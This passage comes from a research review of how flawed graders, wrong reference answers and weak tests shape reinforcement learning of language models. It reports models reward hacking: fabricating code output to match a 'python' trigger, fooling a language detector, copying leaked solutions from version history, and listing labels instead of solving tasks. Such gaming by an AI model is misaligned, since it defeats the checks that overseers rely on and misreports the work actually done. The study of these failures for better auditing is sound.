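The audit worked because the policy kept making the mistakes it had made before training. This persistence also supports the selection account. The three untrained models tended to have trouble with the same tasks. Their leakiness scores correlated at 0.69 to 0.75, so an audit with one model can help find weak tests for another.

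Gupta and Joshi warn that checks on a fixed set of responses may underestimate false positives because the policy's responses change during training. Training revealed false positives on 74 tasks where the 16 samples in Zhang's audit had shown none, but these hardly changed the overall rate.

False positives were also concentrated in a few tasks. Zhang calculates that repairing 18 of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives. Some of those 18 tasks have faulty extra tests, so repairing them would mean correcting the extra tests as well as strengthening the original ones. Zhang didn't train a model on repaired suites, but the small held-out gap suggests that doing so would mainly make the training reward a more accurate measure of progress.

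Repairs can introduce new errors. Rajan had a language model write additional tests for 11 weak tasks and ran them against the known correct solutions. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 rejected the correct solution. Another language model, which read the tests without running them, had approved many such faulty tests. Rajan then discarded the tests that failed this check, asked for replacements, and counted 9 of the 11 tasks as repaired.

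Zhang's audit also requires a stronger set of tests to compare with the original. Without one, a dataset's creators would need another way to recognize wrong programs that pass the original tests, such as using deliberately incorrect fixes, as Rajan did.

### Larger models and harder problems

Zhang's results come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and programs of a few lines. Longer programs can contain more bugs that tests miss, and a stronger policy may be better at finding them. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used language models to write and run the training and analysis code. Zhang made the final decisions about which programs were wrong and had the main figures recomputed from the raw logs. No other group appears to have repeated the comparison with larger models.

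He and colleagues found a larger cost in a related experiment with Qwen3-4B. They trained the model twice on the same 5,000 or so competition problems, once with TACO's tests and once with stronger tests of their own. They then tested it on 105 other problems:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
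| Stronger tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

Training with the weaker tests left the model slightly worse than before at solving problems in one attempt. On that measure, the two trained models differed by 2.5 points, which is fewer than three of the 105 problems, and there was only one run for each set of tests. When the models had ten attempts at each problem, the gap was 7.6 points, or about eight problems, which is harder to explain by chance.

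Lenient grading may not be the cause, because TACO's tests also rejected more correct programs. On programs by a 7-billion-parameter model, they accepted about 79 percent of the correct ones, compared with 92 percent for the stronger tests. Many of the incorrect programs that TACO's tests accepted were also too slow on large inputs, which the tests often miss because their inputs tend to be small. Of all the incorrect programs that the three models in the study wrote, 30 percent were wrong because they ran too slowly. A policy could therefore earn undeserved rewards on many problems by writing simple but slow programs, a habit that gaps specific to single tasks wouldn't encourage.

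In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on the same competition problems using either an existing set of tests or an improved one. The model did clearly better with the improved tests. But the main improvement was that the new tests rejected fewer correct programs, so the experiment doesn't show how much lenient tests alone would harm a model of that size.

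## When repeated passes let a model memorize a mistake

If a problem's reference answer is wrong, training rewards the same mistake every time the policy makes it. Each reward makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat the mistake when training returns to that problem. Over enough passes, a rare mistake can become the policy's usual answer to the problem.

### How the push feeds itself

Suppose the policy answers 9 to the balloon problem 2 percent of the time, and training samples eight rollouts on each visit. At least one rollout will answer 9 on about 15 percent of visits. On the other 85 percent, every reward is 0, so the problem doesn't change the policy.

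When a rollout does answer 9, the log-odds of that answer go up. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If we treat all the other answers as a single alternative, the GRPO update becomes

change in log-odds = step size × σ

where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, 0.33 for one match in eight. The step size stands for everything else that determines how far one visit moves the policy, such as the learning rate. With a step size of 0.2, one match raises the probability of answering 9 from 2.00 to 2.13 percent. The chance that a 9 appears on the next visit then rises from 14.9 to 15.8 percent.

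To track the probability of answering 9 over many passes, we can replace the random push on each visit with its average. The probability is then still about 2.0 percent after one pass and 2.2 percent after ten, but it reaches 18 percent after 100. By that point, a 9 appears in about 80 percent of groups, and the average push is six times as strong as at the start. After another 50 passes, the probability is about 90 percent.

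A real run would be more erratic. The first ten passes have a 20 percent chance of containing no match, and a run with a few early matches would get ahead of the average.

### What makes it faster or slower

The starting probability matters most, because it affects both how often the answer appears and how soon the feedback takes hold. The table applies the same calculation to other cases:

| Starting probability | Step size | After 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
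|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 18% |
| 2% | 1.0 | 2.1% | 3.9% | over 99% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 10.4% | 15% | 96% |

An answer that starts at 0.1 percent would need about 1,900 passes to reach 50 percent, compared with about 120 for one that starts at 2 percent. A higher learning rate increases the effect of each match, so raising it from 0.2 to 1 has the same effect as making five times as many passes.

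A run of a given length makes more passes through a smaller set of problems. For example, a run of 1,000 steps with 64 problems per step makes 100 passes through a set of 640 problems, but only one through a set of 64,000.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so for the same step size, its average push on an answer with a 2 percent probability is only about a third as strong as GRPO's.

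Training on the other problems in the dataset, which the example has ignored so far, usually makes the policy better at this one too. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of answering 9 by 0.02 on each pass. At a step size of 0.2, the mistaken reward outweighs that decrease only if the policy already answers 9 more than about 4 percent of the time. An answer that starts at 2 percent would fade away, while one that starts at 5 percent would become more common.

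This threshold can fall as the policy learns to solve the correctly graded problems. If the opposing push from those problems shrinks from 0.02 to 0.005, the threshold falls to about 1 percent, and a wrong answer whose probability is still 2 percent starts to become more likely.

### How many passes training runs make

The number of passes varies widely even among recent experiments on mistaken rewards and training data:

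| Experiment | Task | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Arithmetic | 1 |
| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics | 3 |
| Zhang | Short Python programs | 3.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Locating screen items | 4 |
| Zhu and Kang | Database queries | 10 |
| Xu and colleagues | Identifying breeds | 24 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Short Python programs | 33 |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* | Mathematics | about 210 |

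Several of these experiments used small datasets of 250 to about 1,200 problems, and a run of the same length on a larger dataset would make fewer passes. In the invented example, an answer that starts with a probability of 2 percent would reach only 3 percent after 33 passes but 97 percent after 210.

The longest run in the table trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,209 problems for 2,000 steps without memorizing the whole dataset. Its training accuracy was still below its ceiling at the end, and its test accuracy improved little after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 105 passes. The policy may have almost never sampled many of the answers it still missed, either because the problem was too hard or because the reference answer was wrong.

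The 3.2 passes listed for Zhang are for the main 400-step runs. The follow-up 800-step runs made about 6.4 passes and also showed no growth in groups where only false positives passed grading. Neither set of runs shows what happens after dozens of passes.

### Why supervised training memorizes sooner

Most of what researchers know about memorized mistakes comes from supervised learning. Chatterjee's networks, trained on digits, learned the correct labels before the wrong ones. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) traces this pattern to a 2017 paper by Arpit and colleagues.

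Baygorrea and Gomes trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, making 200 passes through 60,000 training images in each run. In most runs, they gave wrong labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the images. They measured memorization as the share of mislabelled images for which the network gave the wrong label it had been taught.

They also tracked a score that is zero both when the network has no preference among the digits and when it is certain of one. With up to 40 percent of labels wrong, this score peaked before memorization began. Across all the noise levels from 20 to 80 percent, stopping at the peak gave test accuracy 16.3 points higher, on average, than training to the end or stopping when the training loss levelled off, whichever did better. The later passes therefore lowered test accuracy considerably in these networks. The score was a poor guide at high noise levels,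 where it peaked only after memorization had started, and other established stopping rules did much better.

A model should memorize rare wrong answers much more slowly under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, because reinforcement learning rewards only answers the model generates. Supervised training pushes the model toward the stored answer on every pass, most strongly when the model assigns that answer a low probability. In the two-answer example, with a step size of 0.2 for both methods, supervised training would raise a wrong answer's probability from 2 to 50 percent in about 24 passes, compared with 119 for GRPO. Starting from 0.1 percent, it would take about 40 passes, compared with 1,900 for GRPO.

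### Early agreement and later divergence

A similar sequence occurs with mislabelled problems in reinforcement learning. In runs where half of the reference answers were wrong, Yang and colleagues checked whether the model's most common answer to each problem was truly correct. At first, in a stage they call "Early Correctness Coherence", this accuracy rose at about the same rate on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. Later it kept improving on the correctly labelled problems but fell behind on the mislabelled ones.

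Their explanation is that the correctly labelled problems also teach the policy to solve the mislabelled ones. They derive a limit on how many labels can be wrong before this stops working:

highest tolerable share = c × G / (c × G + W)

G is the average size of the advantages on correctly labelled problems, W is the same quantity on mislabelled ones, and c measures how strongly training on the correct answer to one problem promotes the correct answer to another. If G and W are equal and c is 0.5, up to a third of the labels can be wrong. The result assumes that the policy initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label.

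Yang and colleagues use this formula to explain the early stage, but it may also explain why the two groups of problems later diverge. As the policy gets better at solving the correctly labelled problems, their advantages shrink. If G falls to a quarter of W, the tolerable share in the same example drops from 33 to 11 percent.

This fits Zhu and Kang's finding that average accuracy peaked after about one pass through wrongly labelled data and then fell. But a large share of the labels was wrong in both cases. With only a few wrong labels, the decline might come much later or be too small to notice.

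### Correcting labels before the policy learns them

If the policy finds the right answer before it memorizes the wrong one, the trainer can use that answer to replace the reference. Yang and colleagues do this with a method called Online Label Refinement. For the first few passes, the software records the most common answer to each problem and the share of rollouts that give it. After that, it replaces the stored reference with the current most common answer when two conditions hold:

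- The share of rollouts that give the most common answer has been rising, with an average slope above a set threshold.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has most often been in first place over the earlier passes.

For the balloon problem, 6 might remain the most common answer while its share rises from 50 to 80 percent. The software would then replace the stored 9 with 6, and training would reward the right answer from the next visit on.

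| Wrong labels | Type | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Rarely matched | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 10% | Often matched | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 50% | Rarely matched | 36.1% | 44.9% |
| 50% | Often matched | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 90% | Often matched | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. With 10 percent of labels wrong, correction helped much more when the policy often matched the wrong labels, as expected if those labels were causing the harm. The large gain when 50 percent of labels were wrong and the policy rarely matched them probably came instead from problems that the policy could learn from only after their labels were corrected.

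In Yang and colleagues' tests, this method usually worked best when the corrections started after about five passes. Starting earlier gave less reliable estimates of the slope, and waiting longer meant more training on wrong labels. The method can't repair a mistake that the policy has already memorized, because the policy's most common answer would then be the wrong reference answer.

A standard remedy from supervised learning did badly in the same experiments. It keeps the examples with the smallest loss, on the assumption that correct labels are easier for a network to fit. When half of the labels were wrong and rollouts often matched the wrong labels, this selection reduced average accuracy from 35.5 to 18.1 percent. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the rollouts for a problem earned the same reward, so the method kept many problems that contributed nothing to training.

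### False facts that a single pass reinforces

Some memorization happens within a single pass. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six language models on factual questions and looked for false statements in the reasoning that led to correct final answers. For example, a model might claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona and still correctly name it as the world's highest mountain. The grader checks only the final answer, so the update reinforces the whole response, including the false claim.

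The rewarded answers were right, so these are not grading mistakes in the sense used so far. They are still a good test of whether one rewarded response can have a detectable effect on the model, because each false claim is specific to one question.

The models trained for one pass over 3,609 questions, with eight rollouts per question. To score memorization, Atmakuru and Goyal turned each false claim into a multiple-choice question with the claim and three other answers as options. They tested versions of the model saved at eight points during training on these questions. A claim's score is the average rate at which versions saved after the model made the claim chose it, minus the rate for the last version saved before.

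The average increase was 4.83 percentage points. It was only 0.17 points for false claims about questions not used in training, so the change wasn't just a general rise in the models' confidence. False claims from responses with wrong final answers, which earned no reward for correctness, generally had scores near or below zero. The reward therefore probably caused the increase.

In a sample of 200 of the multiple-choice questions, 39 also happened to include the true answer. The models chose it on 27 of these at the start of training and on 15 after one pass, while their choices of the false claim rose from 8 to 14.

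After a second pass, the models still chose the claims about as often as they had soon after first being rewarded for them, although the second pass also gave them more practice on the same questions. Atmakuru and Goyal tried penalizing drift from the starting model on one dataset, which reduced the average score by only 0.52 points. Their coefficient was 0.001, so a heavier penalty might have a larger effect.

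One pass was therefore enough for a small, lasting increase, but the models already tended to choose many of these false claims. On questions about a set of stories and articles, they chose the false claim 61 to 80 percent of the time before the reward. A wrong answer that the policy gives 2 percent of the time would need a much larger increase to become its usual answer.

The training setup also made memorization easier. Each batch contained only eight questions, and Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own gradient has far more influence in batches of eight than in batches of 64. The story questions covered only 265 texts, with about 14 training questions per text, so the same false belief about a character could earn a reward on several questions. The increase was indeed larger on this dataset (5.66 points) than on general trivia (4.01).

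Atmakuru and Goyal argue that mathematics differs from trivia because trying a wrong path and turning back helps a model derive an answer but not recall a fact. On the trivia questions, the models memorized false claims they had later retracted just as strongly as those they had let stand. The argument about cancelling updates supports the same conclusion, since many other mathematics problems would penalize a faulty rule of algebra, but few other questions would penalize a false belief about one character in one story. The study included no mathematics training, however, so neither explanation has been tested directly.

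### Training on a single problem

The clearest case of a policy learning a mistaken answer comes from training on a single problem, as described in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. The problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The reference answer is 12.8, but a more precise answer is 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in about 58 percent of samples and 12.8 in about 6 percent.

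Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts each. If 6 percent of rollouts answered 12.8, about 52 of the 128 groups would contain at least one such answer at the first step. Before step 100, the policy was already giving the rewarded 12.8 almost every time, instead of the more accurate answer it had originally preferred.

This did no visible harm elsewhere. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 percent to about 74 percent, almost the same as with a training set of 1,209 problems. Much of the improvement came from better formatting, since rewarding any readable final answer raised accuracy to 65.0 percent.

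By step 1,860, after more than a million rollouts on the sail problem, the policy had learned to answer it with meaningless text in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. This behavior didn't spread to other problems; the policy's responses to test problems still read normally, and it scored 74.0 percent on MATH-500.

The paper also reports runs with other reference answers for the same problem:

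| Reference answer | Did the policy learn it? | Best score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7 | Yes | 73.4% |
| 12.8 | Yes | 74.8% |
| 4 | Yes | 57.0% |
| 929725 | No | 64.4% |
| No reward for answers | – | 65.4% |

Training with the unreachable number worked about as well as training with no reward for answers, as expected if the policy never gave that number. When the label was 4, which the model could already produce, it learned to give that answer consistently, but its test score was 7.4 points lower than with the unreachable number. In this case, memorizing a wrong answer did reduce accuracy on other problems.

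The difference between 12.8 and 4 may lie in what the policy has to change. It can get 12.8 by solving the problem correctly and rounding badly at the end. To get 4, it has to make a larger mistake in the calculation or stop before finishing it, and a habit of doing either could affect other problems. The paper compares only test scores, so we don't know which habit the policy learned, if any. There was also only one run for each reference answer.

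Training on a single problem is an extreme case, because no correctly graded problem ever penalizes the bad habit.

Once the policy has memorized an answer, the reward also discourages the policy from changing it. The training software in these runs encouraged varied responses, so the policy still occasionally gave a different answer. When only one rollout in a group differs, it receives a large penalty, and if the memorized answer is wrong, that rollout can be a correct response.

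### Effects on other problems and on the training reward

In an ordinary dataset, a memorized mistake should mostly affect its own problem and close copies of it. A policy that has learned to answer 9 to the question about Jake's balloons might give the same answer if only the name changed. It might also add the extra number if the quantities changed. None of these experiments tested reworded copies, so it is unknown how far such an error would spread.

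Memorized mistakes also make the training reward misleading. Suppose a policy trains on 1,000 problems, 20 of which have wrong reference answers, and at first it solves 80 percent of the problems in each group. It earns rewards on 784 problems. If it then memorizes all 20 wrong answers and nothing else changes, it earns rewards on 804, so its training accuracy rises from 78.4 to 80.4 percent. But the number of problems it solves correctly has fallen from 800 to 784. Held-out accuracy would not improve, so a growing gap between training and held-out accuracy is a warning sign, although memorizing correct answers widens the gap too.

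A model can learn a general pattern even from labels it memorizes, if those labels have something in common. In some of their runs, Baygorrea and Gomes labeled every training image with a digit chosen at random from the nine incorrect ones. The network then classified only 0.5 percent of new images correctly, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing. When they instead chose from all ten digits, so that some labels were right by chance, accuracy was 10.1 percent. The labels in the first case had in common that none was the correct digit, and the network learned to avoid the correct digit on new images too.

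## When mistakes share a hidden feature

Memorized mistakes mostly affect the problems where they occurred. When many mistakes share a feature, they all reward the same behavior, so the policy can learn it in a single pass and use it on new problems. These groups are easy to miss because people usually find and record grading mistakes one at a time.

Suppose a reviewer has logged three wrong answers that a grader accepted:

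| Problem | Reference answer | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to arrange eight books | 40,320 | 40,319 |
| Total repaid on a loan | 18,750 | 18,751 |
| Sum of the first 100 squares | 338,350 | 338,349 |

This grader accepts any answer that is off by one when the reference answer is above 10,000, as it is in all three problems. The reviewer might well miss this and record three isolated errors, because the problems cover different topics and the policy made a different slip in each.

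### A grader that accepts near misses

Gupta and Joshi took their off-by-one example from *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four real mathematics graders that found the flaw in one of them. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that either kept or changed their value, so the right verdict on each rewritten answer was clear in advance.

Three of the graders rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth rejected all 1,081 such answers when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. Someone who saw only its overall acceptance rate of 16.0 percent could easily mistake these errors for random noise.

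The cause is a tolerance of 0.01 percent of the reference answer. That allows an error of 0.5 when the reference is 5,000, 1 when it is 10,000, and 100 when it is a million. When answers are whole numbers, the tolerance therefore has no effect until the reference reaches 10,000.

Xin didn't train a policy with this grader, so its effect on learning is uncertain. A policy would gain nothing by adding 1 to a correct answer, because the grader accepts the correct answer too. But on large answers, it would have no incentive to get the last digits right. Egashira and colleagues used the same tolerance to train a small instruction-tuned model on decimal arithmetic. The model's accuracy levelled off too low, and with looser tolerances it collapsed. Since the answers had several decimal places, the tolerance left room for error on nearly every problem, not only those with large answers.

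Many other features could link mistakes. An annotator might give angles in degrees when the problems ask for radians, or one data source might round all its answers down. A set of programming tasks might never test an empty list. The policy can often recognize such a group of problems from their wording, even if the dataset doesn't label them.

False negatives can also share a feature. For one of the graders in Xin's audit, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the wrong rejections in formats that the grader is supposed to handle. Often the only fault was a period after the answer. A policy could avoid these rejections by leaving out the period, without harming its mathematics.

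### When a shortcut pays

Suppose that on problems with some feature, the grader accepts a shortcut with probability q, and an honest attempt gives the right answer with probability a. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so on average it reinforces the shortcut when q exceeds a. If a share s of the rollouts take the shortcut, the shortcut's average reward exceeds the group's mean by (1 − s)(q − a).

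The table shows average rewards when q is 0.5 and two of eight rollouts take the shortcut. These are the values before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| | Lenient check, a = 0.3 | Lenient check, a = 0.8 | Wrong reference, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of the group | 0.350 | 0.725 | 0.125 |
| Shortcut, relative to the mean | +0.150 | −0.225 | +0.375 |
| Honest attempt, relative to the mean | −0.050 | +0.075 | −0.125 |

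With a lenient check, training reinforces the shortcut if the policy solves 30 percent of the problems honestly, and discourages it if the policy solves 80 percent. So the same flaw can matter early in training but not later. But if the policy adopts the shortcut first, it gets less practice at solving the problems, and its honest success rate may stay low.

A wrong reference is different because the grader also rejects the right answer. Suppose an annotator made the balloon mistake on a whole set of problems, each time adding a number that the question leaves out. A policy that reads carefully gets 80 percent of these problems right and receives no reward for them. A policy that adds every number matches the reference half the time, perhaps because it also makes arithmetic mistakes. Adding every number therefore gets much more reward, and getting better at solving the problems correctly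 doesn't change that.

Few datasets would be wrong on every problem of one type. If a share x of the problems with the feature have wrong references of this kind and the rest are correct, honest work earns (1 − x)a on average and the shortcut earns xq. The shortcut then pays when

x > a / (a + q)

With a at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the shortcut earns more than honest work only if more than 62 percent of the references in the group are wrong. With a at 0.3, the figure is 38 percent. If the checks were lenient instead, honest work would always earn a. The shortcut would then earn more only if more than 60 percent of the problems had lenient checks when a is 0.3, and it would never earn more when a is 0.8.

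The calculation also shows why the policy must be able to detect the feature. If the annotator's mistake affects 5 percent of a dataset and the policy can't distinguish those problems from the rest, adding every number loses reward overall. But if the policy can detect that the affected problems all mention a later purchase, and that most problems mentioning one have wrong references, it can add every number on those problems and solve the others correctly.

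### Planted triggers in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of errors that share a feature by building such errors into a grader. The policy had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can calculate the right answer, the researchers could track the policy's true accuracy throughout training as well as its reward from the flawed grader.

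Each full run lasted 500 steps and used each of 32,000 problems once. The main runs used the DAPO algorithm with two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. The table gives the average accuracy of single attempts at 500 new problems.

| Grader during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
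| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both keywords always earned a reward, but the policy learned a different behavior from each. After opening with "Certainly", it still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every reward was 1, so the groups stopped producing updates and accuracy stopped improving. The Qwen model could still solve 90.0 percent of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 91.0 percent for the model trained with accurate rewards.

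With "python", the policy wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output, rather than just adding the word to an otherwise normal solution. On the problem above, where the correct answer is 79.637, one response ended with −33.054. The grader rewarded these responses anyway, so training replaced a working method with this one.

Accepting answers close to the right one also stopped progress early. By about step 50, the policy had learned to get close enough that the grader accepted almost every wrong answer. Egashira and colleagues then had the grader accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward and lowered the grader's initial error rate, but the policy ended up less accurate than with the two-sided range, especially with OLMo. They suggest that rewarding errors in a single direction taught the policy to overestimate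 or underestimate.

The consistent false negatives did much less damage to accuracy, but the policy still learned from them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every response written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that fooled the language-detection software. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a delay.

These patterns were stable across three random seeds and also appeared with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

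### Starting frequency and conditional advantage

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because they relate differently to correct work. Egashira and colleagues measure this relationship with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would receive from an accurate grader. Suppose a group contains two correct and two incorrect responses, so their true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a phrase appears in one of the correct responses and both incorrect ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

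They also measured how often the policy used each trigger before training. Four of the OLMo runs with three-token triggers show how the two influences combine:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

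The phrases with a positive conditional advantage tend to appear in good solutions. The policy learned to use them more often and kept solving many of the problems, but its accuracy levelled off.

The two phrases with a negative conditional advantage had opposite outcomes. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" disappeared from the policy's responses. It was about half as common at the start, when a group of four rollouts would contain it about 22 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for "Reason step by." One run per trigger isn't enough to show exactly how common a phrase must be for the policy to learn it.

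The disappearance of "let me verify" is surprising because the grader accepted every response that contained it, while honest attempts at first succeeded only about a fifth of the time. Based on the comparison of q with a, the phrase should have spread. A likely explanation is that the policy was also learning from all the groups in which the phrase didn't appear. If those updates favor correct solutions that rarely use the phrase, they can reduce its use faster than its own rewards increase it. To spread, a shortcut must therefore receive more reward than honest work and appear often enough for its rewards to outweigh the rest of training.

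### Triggers that the policy hardly exploited

Small changes to a trigger can prevent the policy from learning it. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept a wrong "python" response only 50 percent of the time, the policy didn't exploit the flaw and learned only slightly more slowly than with accurate rewards. At 80 percent, learning was much slower, but accuracy didn't fully collapse. The Qwen model seemed to be collapsing at first but began to recover after about 100 steps.

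These results mostly fit the comparison of q with a. A model trained with accurate rewards eventually solved more than 80 percent of the problems, so honest work could eventually earn rewards more often than a shortcut rewarded 80 percent of the time, but not more often than one that was always rewarded. It would surpass a shortcut rewarded 50 percent of the time much sooner, apparently before the "python" habit had become common.

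Triggers based on a range of response lengths were also hard to exploit. In most cases the grader accepted fewer than 30 percent of wrong answers throughout training. A policy can't easily hit an exact length, because doing so requires planning the whole response. Wider ranges were easier to hit, and so were ranges around 300, the length responses reached anyway under accurate grading.

A trigger that harms one model can be harmless to another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the base models had no effect on it. The "Certainly" trigger, however, kept its accuracy much lower than the base model's.

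Occasional accurate grading can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate grader on every tenth step, the runs that had levelled off kept improving. The "python" run still collapsed, and preventing the collapse required accurate grading on every second step. The policy usually kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning.

All of these triggers were planted, and they worked on every problem. The same word could earn a reward on 32,000 different problems, while a natural group of mistakes covering 1 percent of them would provide only 320. With a natural group, the policy would also have to learn when the shortcut works, because correct grading elsewhere would penalize it. The experiments are therefore only an analogy for natural groups of mistakes. They show that a policy can learn a rule from a consistent flaw, but not how large a natural group must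 be before a policy learns one from it.

### Natural cases

No published experiment seems to show a policy learning an annotator's rule from a naturally occurring group of wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang came close with references made from a model's own errors, as did Zhang with weak tests. The mistakes in each experiment may have shared a pattern, but neither experiment identified one.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case of a habit spreading from one part of training. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175 percent after that model's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin".

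OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage the playful style of the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

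This was a reward for style rather than a wrong reference answer. A goblin in a metaphor rarely makes an answer wrong, so other training may have done little to discourage it, whereas a bad rule of arithmetic loses reward on correctly graded problems. OpenAI also reused some of the model's responses as examples for supervised training, which could have reinforced the habit. The case shows that a reward limited to one kind of prompt can affect responses to other kinds, but not that wrong answers would spread as easily.

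Leaked solutions are another example of a feature shared by only some problems. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training language models for a mix of tasks, reports that models earned rewards by finding reference solutions left in their working environments. One model retrieved a bug fix from a project's version history, and another copied the target code from a leftover build folder. The copied code was correct, so the grader didn't make a mistake in the usual sense. But looking for a leftover copy is a shortcut that can work on any task with the same leak, however different the bugs are.

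Gupta and Joshi describe a shortcut that models used mostly on hard problems. In a set of logic tasks, the policy was supposed to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether its answer assigned the right labels. Trained models often listed the labels instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks. The comparison of q with a would predict trouble here, because an honest attempt at a hard task seldom succeeds, while a list of labels can pass however hard the rule is to find.

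### Looking for a group of mistakes

The rewards recorded during training usually can't reveal false positives, because the log looks the same whether an accepted answer is right or wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what a trainer can observe during this kind of training is generally not enough to detect them. The paper's remedy uses additional feedback from audits to make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. It works only if this correction outweighs the effect of the flawed rewards.

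An audit can begin as Zhang's did, by scoring a sample of the policy's responses with both the training grader and a better one. The reviewer then checks whether features of the problem or the response predict where the two graders disagree. Useful features include the size and format of the answer, the source of the problem, the annotator, the length of the response and its opening words. In the off-by-one case, the overall error rate was an unremarkable 16 percent, but sorting the answers by size would reveal one group with no errors and another in which the grader was always wrong.

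Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, applied this approach to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to real training problems. Human annotators judged 5,556 of the responses. The table compares their judgments with those of two simple graders, one that required an exact match and one that compared numerical values.

| Form of the answer | Exact match, accuracy | Numerical comparison, accuracy |
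|---|---|---|
| Number with a unit | 60.3% | 100% |
| Small number | 76.3% | 99.2% |
| Answer ending in a period | 83.8% | 75.0% |

The form of an answer helps predict whether a grader will judge it correctly, and the two graders tend to misjudge different forms. The sample was chosen to include cases where graders disagreed, so these figures don't measure how often errors would occur in training.

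Xin also looked at 24,998 groups of eight responses and found that errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, eight responses provide only about as much evidence about errors as 1.7 independent ones. This doesn't establish that mistakes on different problems share a feature, because a wrong stored answer can cause the grader to misjudge every correct response to a single problem, which also produces a high correlation within the group. Xin notes that problem difficulty may explain part of the correlation too.

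To test for a shared feature, a reviewer can fit a simple model that predicts grading errors from the listed features, then test it on different problems. If responses to the same problem are used for both fitting and testing, the model may succeed just by identifying that problem. If it predicts errors on new problems better than the average error rate does, the errors have something in common. Failure is weaker evidence that they don't, since the relevant feature may not be on the list.

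The audit also has to be large enough to include several problems from the group, because one example doesn't reveal a pattern. If the group makes up 1 percent of the problems, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 500 would include about five. If the reviewer already suspects a feature, it is more efficient to sample problems that have it and compare them with similar problems that don't.

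Another sign is a false-positive rate that grows during training. In Zhang's experiment with weak unit tests, the share of rewards that went to false positives stayed almost flat. In Egashira and colleagues' runs with "Certainly", the policy learned to use the word, so the grader eventually accepted nearly every wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

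The number of false positives can be misleading by itself. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are wrong early in training and the grader accepts 40 of them. Later, only 200 are wrong and the grader accepts 30. The number of false positives has fallen, but the false-positive rate has risen from 5 to 15 percent. The rate could have risen without the policy learning to exploit the grader, because the policy may have stopped making only the mistakes that the grader catches.

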